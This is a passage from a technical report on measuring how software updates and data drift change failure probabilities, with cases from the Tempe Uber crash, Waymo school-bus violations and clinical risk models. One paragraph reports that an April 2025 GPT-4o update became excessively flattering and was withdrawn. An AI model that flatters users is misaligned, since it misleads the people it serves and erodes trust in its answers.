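The rule for similar components needs separate failure probabilities for the kind of situation that triggers the defect and for everything else. If one of a thousand cars with version 1.2 fails, the others would probably fail in the same situation because they have the same defect, but we may learn almost nothing about how they behave in unrelated situations. A single multiplier like the 37 for diesel generators would therefore be too low for situations that trigger the defect and too high for the rest. A successful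 test on another car is reassuring only if it includes the kind of situation that triggers the defect.

The exposure rules need the most changes. When an update introduces a defect, the investigator can usually tell when it began from the installation time in the car's log. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a pump that a maintenance crew leaves broken, for which analysts count the whole time it is broken. For software, the period runs from when that car installed the faulty update to when it installed the fix.

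The date of the last success is also much less informative for software. A pump that passed its test on June 1 was working that day, but perception software that correctly handled an obstacle on June 1 may already have had the defect and not yet received an input that triggered it. If so, starting the exposure period after the last success would make it too short.

The analyst should raise the miss probability for the whole period rather than set the miss to TRUE. Suppose a car runs version 1.2 for a month and meets 1,000 obstacles. At version 1.2's rate of one miss in 500, the expected number of misses is two, compared with 0.5 on version 1.0. Setting the miss to TRUE all month would imply 1,000 misses, and setting it to TRUE for half the month (t/2) would still imply 500. In its handbook, the NRC likewise tells analysts not to use t/2 for a hidden condition that only makes failure more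 likely.

The half-interval rule can still help if the installation log is missing. If the car had version 1.1 at a service on June 1 and version 1.2 at a service on July 1, and the update was equally likely to arrive on any day between them, June 16 is a reasonable estimate. The one-year cap is less useful, because an investigator who wants to know how many failures a defect caused should count the entire period, even if it is three years.

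### Replay across versions

In a replay, engineers run the stored input from the incident on several versions of the software and compare the outputs. They should include at least the version that was running during the incident, the one before it and the current one. The table shows how to read the results for software that always gives the same output for the same input.

| Earlier version | Version at the incident | Later version | What the result suggests |
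|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | An update introduced the failure on this input, and a later one removed it |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | An update introduced the failure, and it is still there |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | The weakness is older than the incident version, and a later update removed it for this input |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The weakness is long-standing, or the input lacks the information needed for a correct answer |
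| Either | Correct | Either | The replay has not reproduced the incident, so the other columns are not yet meaningful |

The last row shows why to replay the incident version even though its original output is on record. If that version answers correctly in the replay, the replay differs from the incident in some way, perhaps in a setting, the hardware or the timing of the sensor data. Engineers should find the difference before they draw conclusions about other versions.

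If the earlier version was correct and the incident version was wrong, the engineers can also use replay to find the responsible update. They test the version halfway between the two, then repeat this within the half where the result changes from correct to wrong. Six replays are enough to search 64 updates. The search is reliable only if the failure persisted once it appeared. If the failure came and went, the search will find an update that introduced it, but perhaps not the one that led to the incident.

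When a model's answers are partly random, each version needs many replays. If the incident version fails on 1% of attempts at this input, it takes about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The result for each version is then a failure rate rather than "correct" or "wrong".

Replaying only the failed input also gives an unfair comparison between versions. Suppose two versions each miss one obstacle in 500, but their misses are unrelated. If engineers replay an obstacle that one version missed, the other will almost certainly detect it, whichever version failed first. Replay can show whether a version handles the failed input, but engineers have to estimate that version's overall miss rate from inputs that nobody chose because of a failure.

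A car's stored recording is also limited to what the sensors detected on the route the car took. Once a different version brakes or steers differently, the car would be in another position and its sensors would detect something else. From then on, engineers need to simulate the scene, and the result depends on assumptions about the brakes, the road and the other people involved.

### The re-run of the Tempe crash

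Uber ran its September 2018 software on the Tempe crash after the NTSB asked what effect the company's changes would have had. The test shows several of these limits. If the detection result is right, the claim that braking more than four seconds before impact would have prevented the crash is plausible. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the car was roughly 80 metres away four seconds before impact. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 20² / (2 × 80), or 2.5 m/s², which is well below the 7 m/s² maximum that even the old software allowed.

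The test could not show which change made the difference. According to the NTSB, the September version contained "other changes" besides the fixes to tracking and braking. After one of the changes made since the crash, the software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk. To separate the effects, Uber would have had to add the changes one at a time and rerun the test after each.

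The test also could not show when the weakness had entered the software, because the NTSB's account of it includes no version earlier than the one in the crash. In the replay table, the incident version would be marked wrong, the later version correct, and the earlier column left blank. The weakness might have come from a recent update or from a design decision made years before. According to Uber's records, cited by the NTSB, the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. This suggests that the weakness rarely caused a collision, although the software presumably changed many times over that period.

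A better result on the Tempe recording also doesn't rule out more false alarms, because software that brakes more readily would do better on it even if it also braked for shadows and plastic bags. Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for nonexistent hazards had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that is little evidence of how the new software would behave at the speed of the crash.

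Volvo simulated the other branch of the tree, the emergency brake that was off, with 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle, which is more informative than simulating a single crossing. According to the NTSB, the brake avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and chose the variations to cover a range of possibilities, not to match how often each would occur, so the three collisions don't imply that the brake fails 15% of the time. The NTSB concluded only that some of the changes after the crash "could have directly affected the outcome".

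### When the routing log is missing

Sometimes the investigator knows which configurations were in use but not which one handled the failed request. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. If configuration v handled a share w_v of the requests and fails with probability p_v, then

P(v | failure) = w_v p_v / Σ w_u p_u

where the sum covers all the configurations and equals the exposure-weighted average failure probability.

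In the worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting incident, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If 5% of misrouted requests fail and 1% of the others do, then out of 10,000 requests, 1,600 are misrouted and 80 of those fail, while 84 of the remaining 8,400 fail. The chance that any one of these 164 failures came from a misrouted request is 80/164, or 49%. The invented rates of 10% and 2% in the earlier example would give the same answer, because only the ratio of the two failure rates matters.

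The investigator often won't know this ratio, and it has a large effect. If misrouted requests fail twice as often as the others, the chance that a failure came from the wrong server is 28%, and if they fail 20 times as often, it is 79%. The share of misrouted requests matters just as much. With the fivefold ratio, the chance is only 4% for a failure in early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and below 1% for a customer on Amazon Bedrock, where the share never exceeded 0.18%.

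Details of the failure can help determine whether the request was misrouted. Suppose a certain kind of garbled output appears in 30% of failures on the wrong servers and 10% of failures on the right ones. Seeing it triples the odds that the request was misrouted, from 80:84 to 240:84, raising the probability from 49% to 74%.

The 49% is the probability that a failed request was misrouted, which can be higher than the probability that misrouting caused the failure. At the normal failure rate of 1%, 16 of the 1,600 misrouted requests would have failed on the right servers too. If those same 16 also fail on the wrong servers, misrouting caused 64 of the 164 failures, or 39%.

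Putting the 49% back into the tree as a weight would also be a mistake. The probability that a random request would fail in that hour was 0.16 × 5% + 0.84 × 1%, or 1.64%. Replacing the 16% with 49% gives about 2.95%, which is too high because the 49% was itself inferred from the failure. Routing was sticky, however, so 2.95% would be the right estimate for the same user's next request if that request was sure to go to the same server.

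### One default or several numbers

There is a good case for always crediting the configuration that was running at the incident. It is the one that failed, and crediting it treats the software like every other part of the system. The NRC similarly wants its models to represent the plant "as-built, as-operated". A fixed default also makes it harder for either side in a dispute to choose a version because it gives a convenient answer, and it makes investigations easier to compare, since readers know which configuration the main number describes.

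Reporting several versions is useful because the differences between them are often more informative than any single number. In the carmaker's example, the difference between versions 1.0 and 1.2 shows how far the software had moved from its safety assessment, and the difference between 1.2 and 1.3 shows how much the patch helped. The NRC's calculation for degraded equipment likewise compares two states of the same plant. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while equipment is degraded, the NRC calculates both the conditional probability and the increase, then uses the higher one as the official result.

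When a report gives results for several versions, people will quote whichever number suits them. Each extra version also needs its own evidence, and a table can make the results for a well-tested version and a barely tested one look equally certain. The best compromise is to use the incident configuration for the main result and add other versions only when a question requires them, with the question written next to each number. The investigator should choose these versions before calculating the results.

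The default is hardest to apply when the incident configuration was short-lived. One configuration in the Claude Code episode lasted three days. That much use may produce few or no recorded failures, and the company may never have tested that exact combination of settings and code. The investigator then has to estimate the configuration's failure probability largely from the versions before and after it, which requires knowing how much each update changed.

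## Measuring how an update changes the error rate

The best way to measure how much an update changed the error rate is a paired test, in which engineers run the old and new versions on the same inputs.

### Fixed cases and newly broken cases

Suppose engineers try both versions on 10,000 inputs. The old version gets 500 wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
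|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 300 cases and broke 200 others. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the 500 inputs on which the versions disagree. If the update made no difference overall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. We would then expect about 250 fixed cases, with a standard deviation of about 11, so 300 is far outside the normal range. With b cases fixed and c newly broken, the test statistic is

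(b − c)² / (b + c) = (300 − 200)² / 500 = 20

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and a value of 20 or more in about eight tests per million. The new version is therefore almost certainly better on average. Its error rate is one percentage point lower, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.44 points. If the engineers had tested each version on its own random sample of 10,000 inputs, the margin would have been 0.57 points, because one version might have received harder inputs than the other.

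An update can lower the average error rate and still raise the probability of the fault tree's top event, here a collision. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 inputs show pedestrians at night. The old version missed 10 of them and the new one misses 60, while misses on all other obstacles fell from 490 to 340. The emergency brake fails to act on half of the misses when the obstacle is a pedestrian at night, but on only one in 50 for other obstacles. The old version then causes 490/50 + 10/2, or about 15 collisions per 10,000 obstacles. The new version causes 340/50 + 60/2, or about 37, which is two and a half times as many, even though it misses a fifth fewer obstacles.

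The analyst should run a separate paired test for each branch of the fault tree where the consequences differ, and choose the branches before looking at the results. Searching through 20 groups of inputs afterwards, with a 5% threshold for each, will produce about one false alarm on average even if the update changed nothing.

Small groups need an exact calculation instead of the formula. Suppose an update breaks five night-time cases and fixes none. If breaking and fixing a case were equally likely, the chance of all five disagreements going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. This is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the result isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't justify releasing the software without looking at the five cases.

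With language models, some cases that look newly broken are noise. If a model fails on a particular input 10% of the time, exactly one of two runs of the same version will fail on that input 18% of the time. Engineers can measure this noise by running the old version twice. If 150 answers go from right to wrong between those two runs, most of the 200 "newly broken" cases in the table could be chance, although the fall in the average from 500 errors to 400 would still be real. To find the cases that are truly worse, engineers need repeated runs, as in a replay.

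### Regressions in practice

A case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong is called a regression, or a "negative flip" in research on image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce negative flips by giving extra weight during training to examples that the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would be more likely to classify them correctly too.

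The measured effect of an update can depend heavily on the choice of test inputs, as an early dispute about language models shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a test with only composite numbers would have shown a large improvement. When Chen and colleagues later included both primes and composites, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

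Tests can also fail to measure the behaviour that gets worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI also thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together. Anthropic's prompt change in April 2026 likewise passed the first set of evaluations and failed a broader one.

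### Many updates that are each "not much worse"

Companies often accept an update that is slightly worse on some measure because it is cheaper, faster or better at something else. This is reasonable for one update, but the losses can add up. If a perception system misses 1% of obstacles and each update is allowed to raise that rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, ten updates can double it while each stays within the limit.

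Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A new drug can be approved if it is "non-inferior" to an existing one, meaning worse by no more than a set margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, effectiveness can gradually decline.

Medical software has the same problem, and its updates come much faster. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies update diagnostic software without a new review each time, as long as they followed a procedure the agency had approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses simulations to compare rules that such a procedure might contain.

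The software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. An update was approved only if it was shown to be better on at least one of these measures and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The approval rules differed in which earlier version the update was compared with.

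In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns getting worse. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The average final sensitivity over 50 runs was as follows:

| Approval rule | Steadily declining proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
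|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version and limit bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 |

When the proposed updates got steadily worse and each was compared only with the last approved version, the share of ill patients the software missed rose from 21.2% to 28.5%, an increase of about a third. Specificity fell by a similar amount. These changes took fewer than nine approved updates on average.

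Comparing each update with the original version prevented most of that loss but failed in the other simulation, because once the software had improved, an update could undo much of the gain and still compare well with the original. The rule in the last row, which requires an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far, did well in both simulations. It keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.

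The strict rule also slows down good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 under the strict rule and 0.790 when the company could release everything at once.

Feng and colleagues designed the simulation that produced the fall to 0.715 to show bio-creep, so the figure is not a forecast. When they simulated a company that only retrained the same model on more data, every rule that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95. They also assumed in most of the simulations that the patients stayed the same. When they let conditions change so that the better of two versions kept switching, the strict rule ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) examines approval rules for data that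 change over time.

An investigator should test the incident version directly against the version that the safety assessors examined. Adding up the results of the individual updates is less reliable if each test used different inputs, because the tests' errors accumulate. With ten updates and a margin of 0.44 points for each, the total has a margin of about 1.4 points. If every test used the same inputs, the changes add up exactly to the difference between the first and last versions. But a company that uses the same inputs for years may tune its software to them, and the test results will then look better than its performance on the road.

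### Comparing failures before and after an update

When nobody can run the old version any more, or failures are too rare to appear in a test, the investigator has to compare field failures before and after the update, dividing each count by its exposure.

A standard test for this comparison treats the failures in each period as a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently and at a constant rate within the period. Suppose there were n₁ failures during exposure t₁ before the update and n₂ during exposure t₂ after it. If the rate did not change, each of the n₁ + n₂ failures had the same probability of falling in the later period:

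t₂ / (t₁ + t₂)

The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For example, suppose a fleet has 20 failures in the million miles before an update and 10 in the next million, so the observed rate halves. If the update had no effect, each failure would be equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. In 30 tosses, the chance of ten or fewer heads is about 5%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 10%. Field counts are often this small, so the test can easily miss a real improvement.

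The calculation also depends on having the right exposure and on counting failures the same way in both periods. Both were problems when Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, tried to stop its cars from driving past school buses.

### Waymo and school buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to a software release of August 20. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it.

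The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that more cars were passing school buses and found the cause. The company installed a fix between November 5 and November 17, outside its normal release schedule, and filed the recall on December 10. By then all 3,067 affected vehicles had the fix, so an investigator should split the record at the rollout of the fix rather than at the recall.

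The school district in Austin, Texas, records illegal passes with cameras on its buses. In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. The district's videos of the 19 violations cover August 19 to November 14, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so all of them happened before the rollout ended.

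The violations continued after it ended. *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* (Fox Business) reports one on December 1, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports a total of 24 by mid-January.

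The January 12 violation had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been investigating since October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the investigation started after a media report about a car in Atlanta. In November 2026 NHTSA replaced that investigation with a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles.

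| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the release in which the defect appeared | Waymo |
| September 22 | First known failure from the defect | Waymo |
| September 22 | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta | NHTSA |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation | NHTSA |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix | Waymo |
| November 14 | Last of the first 19 violations in Austin | Fox 7 Austin |
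| December 1 | Another violation in Austin | Fox Business |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall | Waymo |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Two more incidents in Austin | NTSB |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens the recall query | Claims Journal |

### Did the fix work?

There were 19 violations in the 13 weeks from August 19 to November 17. If the total of 24 covers the period up to January 14, there were five more in the next 8.3 weeks, and the weekly rate fell by 59%. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of so few of the 24 falling in the later period would be about 5%, so the fix seems to have helped. The January 14 incident may be a 25th violation, which would slightly weaken the evidence of improvement.

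However, school buses don't run during the holidays. If the schools closed for one week at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas, ignoring shorter breaks, the later period has only 5.4 school weeks. The apparent improvement then shrinks to 37%, and the chance of seeing so few violations if nothing had changed rises to 25%.

The date of the split matters even more:

| Method | Before | After | Change in weekly rate |
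|---|---|---|---|
| Split after November 17, calendar weeks | 19 in 13.0 weeks | 5 in 8.3 weeks | −59% |
| Split after November 17, school weeks | 19 in 13.0 weeks | 5 in 5.4 weeks | −37% |
| Split at November 5, school weeks | 14 in 11.2 weeks | 10 in 7.2 weeks | +11% |

Splitting the data at November 5 makes the fix look slightly harmful because it counts five violations during the rollout as failures of the new version, though some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo which version the car was running in each incident.

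The totals also include violations with several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between September 25 and November 14, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among them. If the fix removed the defect completely and the other causes produced seven violations every 13 weeks, we would expect about three violations in the later period, and the chance of five or more would be about 17%. Austin's counts are therefore compatible both with a fix that completely removed the defect and with one that did nothing.

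In a fault tree, this defect and a wrong answer from a remote worker would be separate basic events under an OR gate, so removing the defect cannot push the total below the rate the other events produce. Violations from every cause count when assessing whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, but only those caused by the defect should count when assessing whether the November update repaired it. Identifying them requires the car's own record of why it moved.

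### The missing exposure

Each stopped bus that a car meets is a separate demand, so weeks are a poor measure of exposure. If Waymo's Austin fleet grew during the autumn, its cars would have met more stopped buses per week, and they improved by more than the weekly counts show. NHTSA estimated the national fleet at 2,000 cars in October, and Waymo's December recall covered 3,067, although some of that difference may come from how NHTSA made its estimate.

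Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country (Education Week, 2026). That figure is too vague for calculating a probability of failure on demand. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, the figure is national, and it may include buses that were not stopping for children. NHTSA asked Waymo, in its information request, for the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered. With that number, split by date and software version, it would be straightforward to compare failure rates before and after an update.

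Exposure also matters for Waymo's claim, reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Ekbatani reports that Austin's bus cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, apparently per year, or about 194 a week over 36 school weeks. Waymo's cars had about 0.9 a week after the fix, or 0.5% of the total. They did better than average only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and the counts don't include that share.

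A separate test would not have settled it either. In December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, where the company tested two cars for four hours. If a car fails at one stopped bus in 100 on average, it still has a 37% chance of passing 100 buses without a failure. The district's head of transportation said two or three more violations followed the test.

### What NHTSA's majority means

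According to Claims Journal, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. This doesn't show whether the fix lowered the rate, because the period after it is much longer. If violations ran at a steady rate for the nine weeks from mid-September to November 17, then at a third of that rate for the next 30 school weeks, there would be ten later violations for every nine earlier ones. Most would come after the fix even though the rate had fallen by two-thirds. Most could also come after the fix if the rate had not fallen at all.

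Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't do the calculation. The finding shows that the November update did not stop the violations, but not whether the update reduced them, or by how much.

Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026. If that account is complete and the authorities kept issuing citations as before, it is strong evidence of improvement. At Austin's rate of 0.9 violations per school week, 20 school weeks without a violation would be almost impossible by chance. But the improvement would be due to the configurations Waymo has run since March, including any new instructions for its remote workers, so an investigator can't use the later record to estimate the failure probability for January 12.

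### Other traps in before-and-after comparisons

Publicity can change how many failures people find. Austin's school district began checking its footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta incident, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, and its bus drivers had not reported any violations. If the district had relied on drivers' reports, the count might have jumped from zero to several a week once drivers started paying attention. Because the cameras had been running all along, the district could count the earlier violations too. NHTSA's national count is more vulnerable to publicity if it depends on media reports and complaints, which probably became more common after the story spread.

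Regression to the mean creates the opposite error. Companies tend to release fixes after unusually bad periods, which are likely to be followed by more normal ones anyway. If a fleet averages four violations a month and the company releases a fix after a month with eight, the next month will probably have about four even if the fix does nothing. The investigator can reduce this error by using a longer baseline or leaving out the period that prompted the fix. But a longer baseline may include an older version. Waymo's defect reached most cars only in mid-September, so Austin's August violations probably provide little evidence about it.

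Other safety measures can also reduce the count. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours. Waymo refused, but if it had agreed, violations would have fallen sharply whichever version of the software the cars were running.

Companies often ship several changes together. Waymo's November release contained the fix and "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so even perfect field data would measure only their combined effect. The combined effect is enough for a fault tree, but it does not show which change made the difference, just as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash did not.

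Tesla's Autopilot recall is even harder to evaluate because drivers could change the remedy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls meant to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot was steering. NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, in April 2024 after crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, that drivers could easily reverse that part, and that Tesla had released further updates for related problems outside the recall.

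Comparing crashes per mile before and after the recall date would mix cars that had the full remedy, cars that had only part of it, and cars that also had later changes. Comparing owners who opted in to stricter warnings with those who did not would also be misleading, because careful drivers may be more likely to opt in. The investigator would need a log of each car's settings over time and, ideally, crash rates for the same drivers before and after they changed the settings.

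## Measuring drift when the component has not changed

An investigator can split the failure record at the date of an update, but drift rarely has such a date. An old test result may still be usable after drift, but only if the investigator knows what kind of drift occurred.

### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians classify drift by what changes and what stays fixed:

- Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the right answer to any of them. This happens when a fleet starts to drive more at night.
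- Label shift changes how common each true class is, while the cases within each class look the same as before. In flu season, more of the patients that a diagnostic program assesses have flu, but their symptoms are the usual ones.
- Concept shift changes the right answer to the same input. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, imagine a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children. A program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, would then underestimate the risk for a child whose age and vital signs had previously pointed to a low one.

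Covariate shift does not change the error rate within a narrow enough stratum, meaning a group of similar cases such as obstacles at night. Label shift does not change it within each true class, so a program that misses 10% of flu patients still misses 10% of them when their number triples. Concept shift can change the error rate in any stratum.

Real drift often combines more than one kind of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an epidemic makes a disease more common, while mutations and partly effective vaccines can change its symptoms.

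### Reweighting an old test result

If the error rates within the strata still hold, the investigator can weight them by the new mix of inputs, as with a mix of configurations:

p = Σ share of exposure × error rate

Suppose perception software misses 1% of obstacles by day and 6% at night, and that 10% of obstacles come at night. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%, or 1.5%. In winter, the share at night rises to 40%, and the overall rate becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6%, or 3%. The overall rate has doubled, although the miss rates by day and at night have not changed. A fault tree for a crash at night should use the 6% rate, and darkness may also make the emergency brake less effective.

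The calculation goes wrong if the strata are too broad. Suppose the 6% is an average of 3% on lit streets and 9% on unlit roads, with equal numbers of obstacles on each. If all the extra night driving is on unlit roads, the true overall rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% + 0.35 × 9%, or 3.9%. The calculation also fails when a stratum is missing from the release test. If the engineers never tested the software in snow, they can't get its error rate in snow by reweighting their other results.

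The formula cannot account for concept shift. Suppose a new law requires cars to give way to scooters waiting at the kerb. This reverses the right answer for 2% of daytime inputs, all of which the software used to handle correctly. Its daytime error rate rises from 1% to 3%, and its overall rate from 1.5% to 3.3%. The formula still gives 1.5%, because the release test counted the old answers as correct.

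### A risk score for US veterans

The Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the original formula to recalculate the score for more than five million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020, and compared the scores with what happened to the patients. The score went live only in January 2019, so the scores for earlier years are a reconstruction.

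The researchers looked mainly at the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. The share of this flagged group who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the researchers put the increase in false positives at 18,288. That looks like a score getting worse, but the full counts suggest a different explanation:

| Per 100 veterans | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and had the outcome | 1.82 | 1.42 |
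| Flagged, but did not have it | 8.17 | 8.57 |
| Not flagged, but had it | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| Total wrong | 10.11 | 10.11 |

The share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the flagged group was still a tenth of all veterans. If the score had identified the same share of the people at risk as in 2016, about 14.4% of flagged veterans would have had the outcome in the final year, almost the same as the observed figure. So label shift and the fixed size of the flagged group account for nearly all of the decline. Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 of the score's inputs had shifted, but retraining the score without the inputs they had linked to the drift did not reduce it.

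The effect of drift on a fault tree therefore depends on which error the basic event describes. The probability that the score fails to flag a patient who then has the outcome is about 52% in both years, but the probability that a flagged patient is a false alarm rises from about 82% to 86%.

### Clinical systems left unchanged for two years

Other models do get worse at telling cases apart. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds in that time, and each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

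The study reports AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who has the outcome than for a random patient who does not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks match reality. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before release | First six months | Later | Slope before release | First six months | Later |
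|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

For the deterioration and sepsis models, AUROC had barely changed after six months, but the predicted risks were already unreliable. The decline in calibration was associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, and had little to do with changes in patients' demographics. Kopanitsa, the study's only author, does not identify the systems, so outsiders cannot check the figures. An investigator also could not use an AUROC in a fault tree, which needs the share of cases missed at the hospital's threshold.

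The link with missing inputs is a reason to ask for the change logs of everything that supplies data to the component. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examines breast cancer models after an update to the ultrasound software that produces their images, and reports that some still performed well while others did not. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-imaging algorithm at the Mayo Clinic whose weekly runs dropped to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans. The images no longer reached the algorithm, which was itself intact.

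Drift can also make a model better for one purpose and worse for another. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, which the hospital did not use for real patients. They then tested the model on the 455,496 visits of the next six years. The share of visits it classified wrongly fell from 18.6% to 17.0%, but its predicted probabilities drifted away from the true admission rates. Its forecast of the beds needed each day went from almost exact to wrong by 7.4 beds on average.

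In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported the much-quoted finding that models got worse with age in 91% of the cases they examined. They combined four types of model with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data and tested it after a random delay.

The 91% is a poor guide to how often deployed components degrade. All the models predicted quantities, such as a flight delay, rather than classes. Of the 32 datasets, 15 were for US airports and 11 for share prices, so many of the pairs were near-repeats. The researchers also excluded datasets with abrupt changes. The percentage does not show how large the declines were, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading it as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade. A more useful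 finding is that on the same data one model stayed accurate for years while another began to fail after about a year, so a change in the data cannot by itself show how much the error rate has changed.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

Counting a component's errors requires knowing the right answers, or labels. These are often missing in the field, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not record that there was one. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the error rate from the component's inputs and outputs alone.

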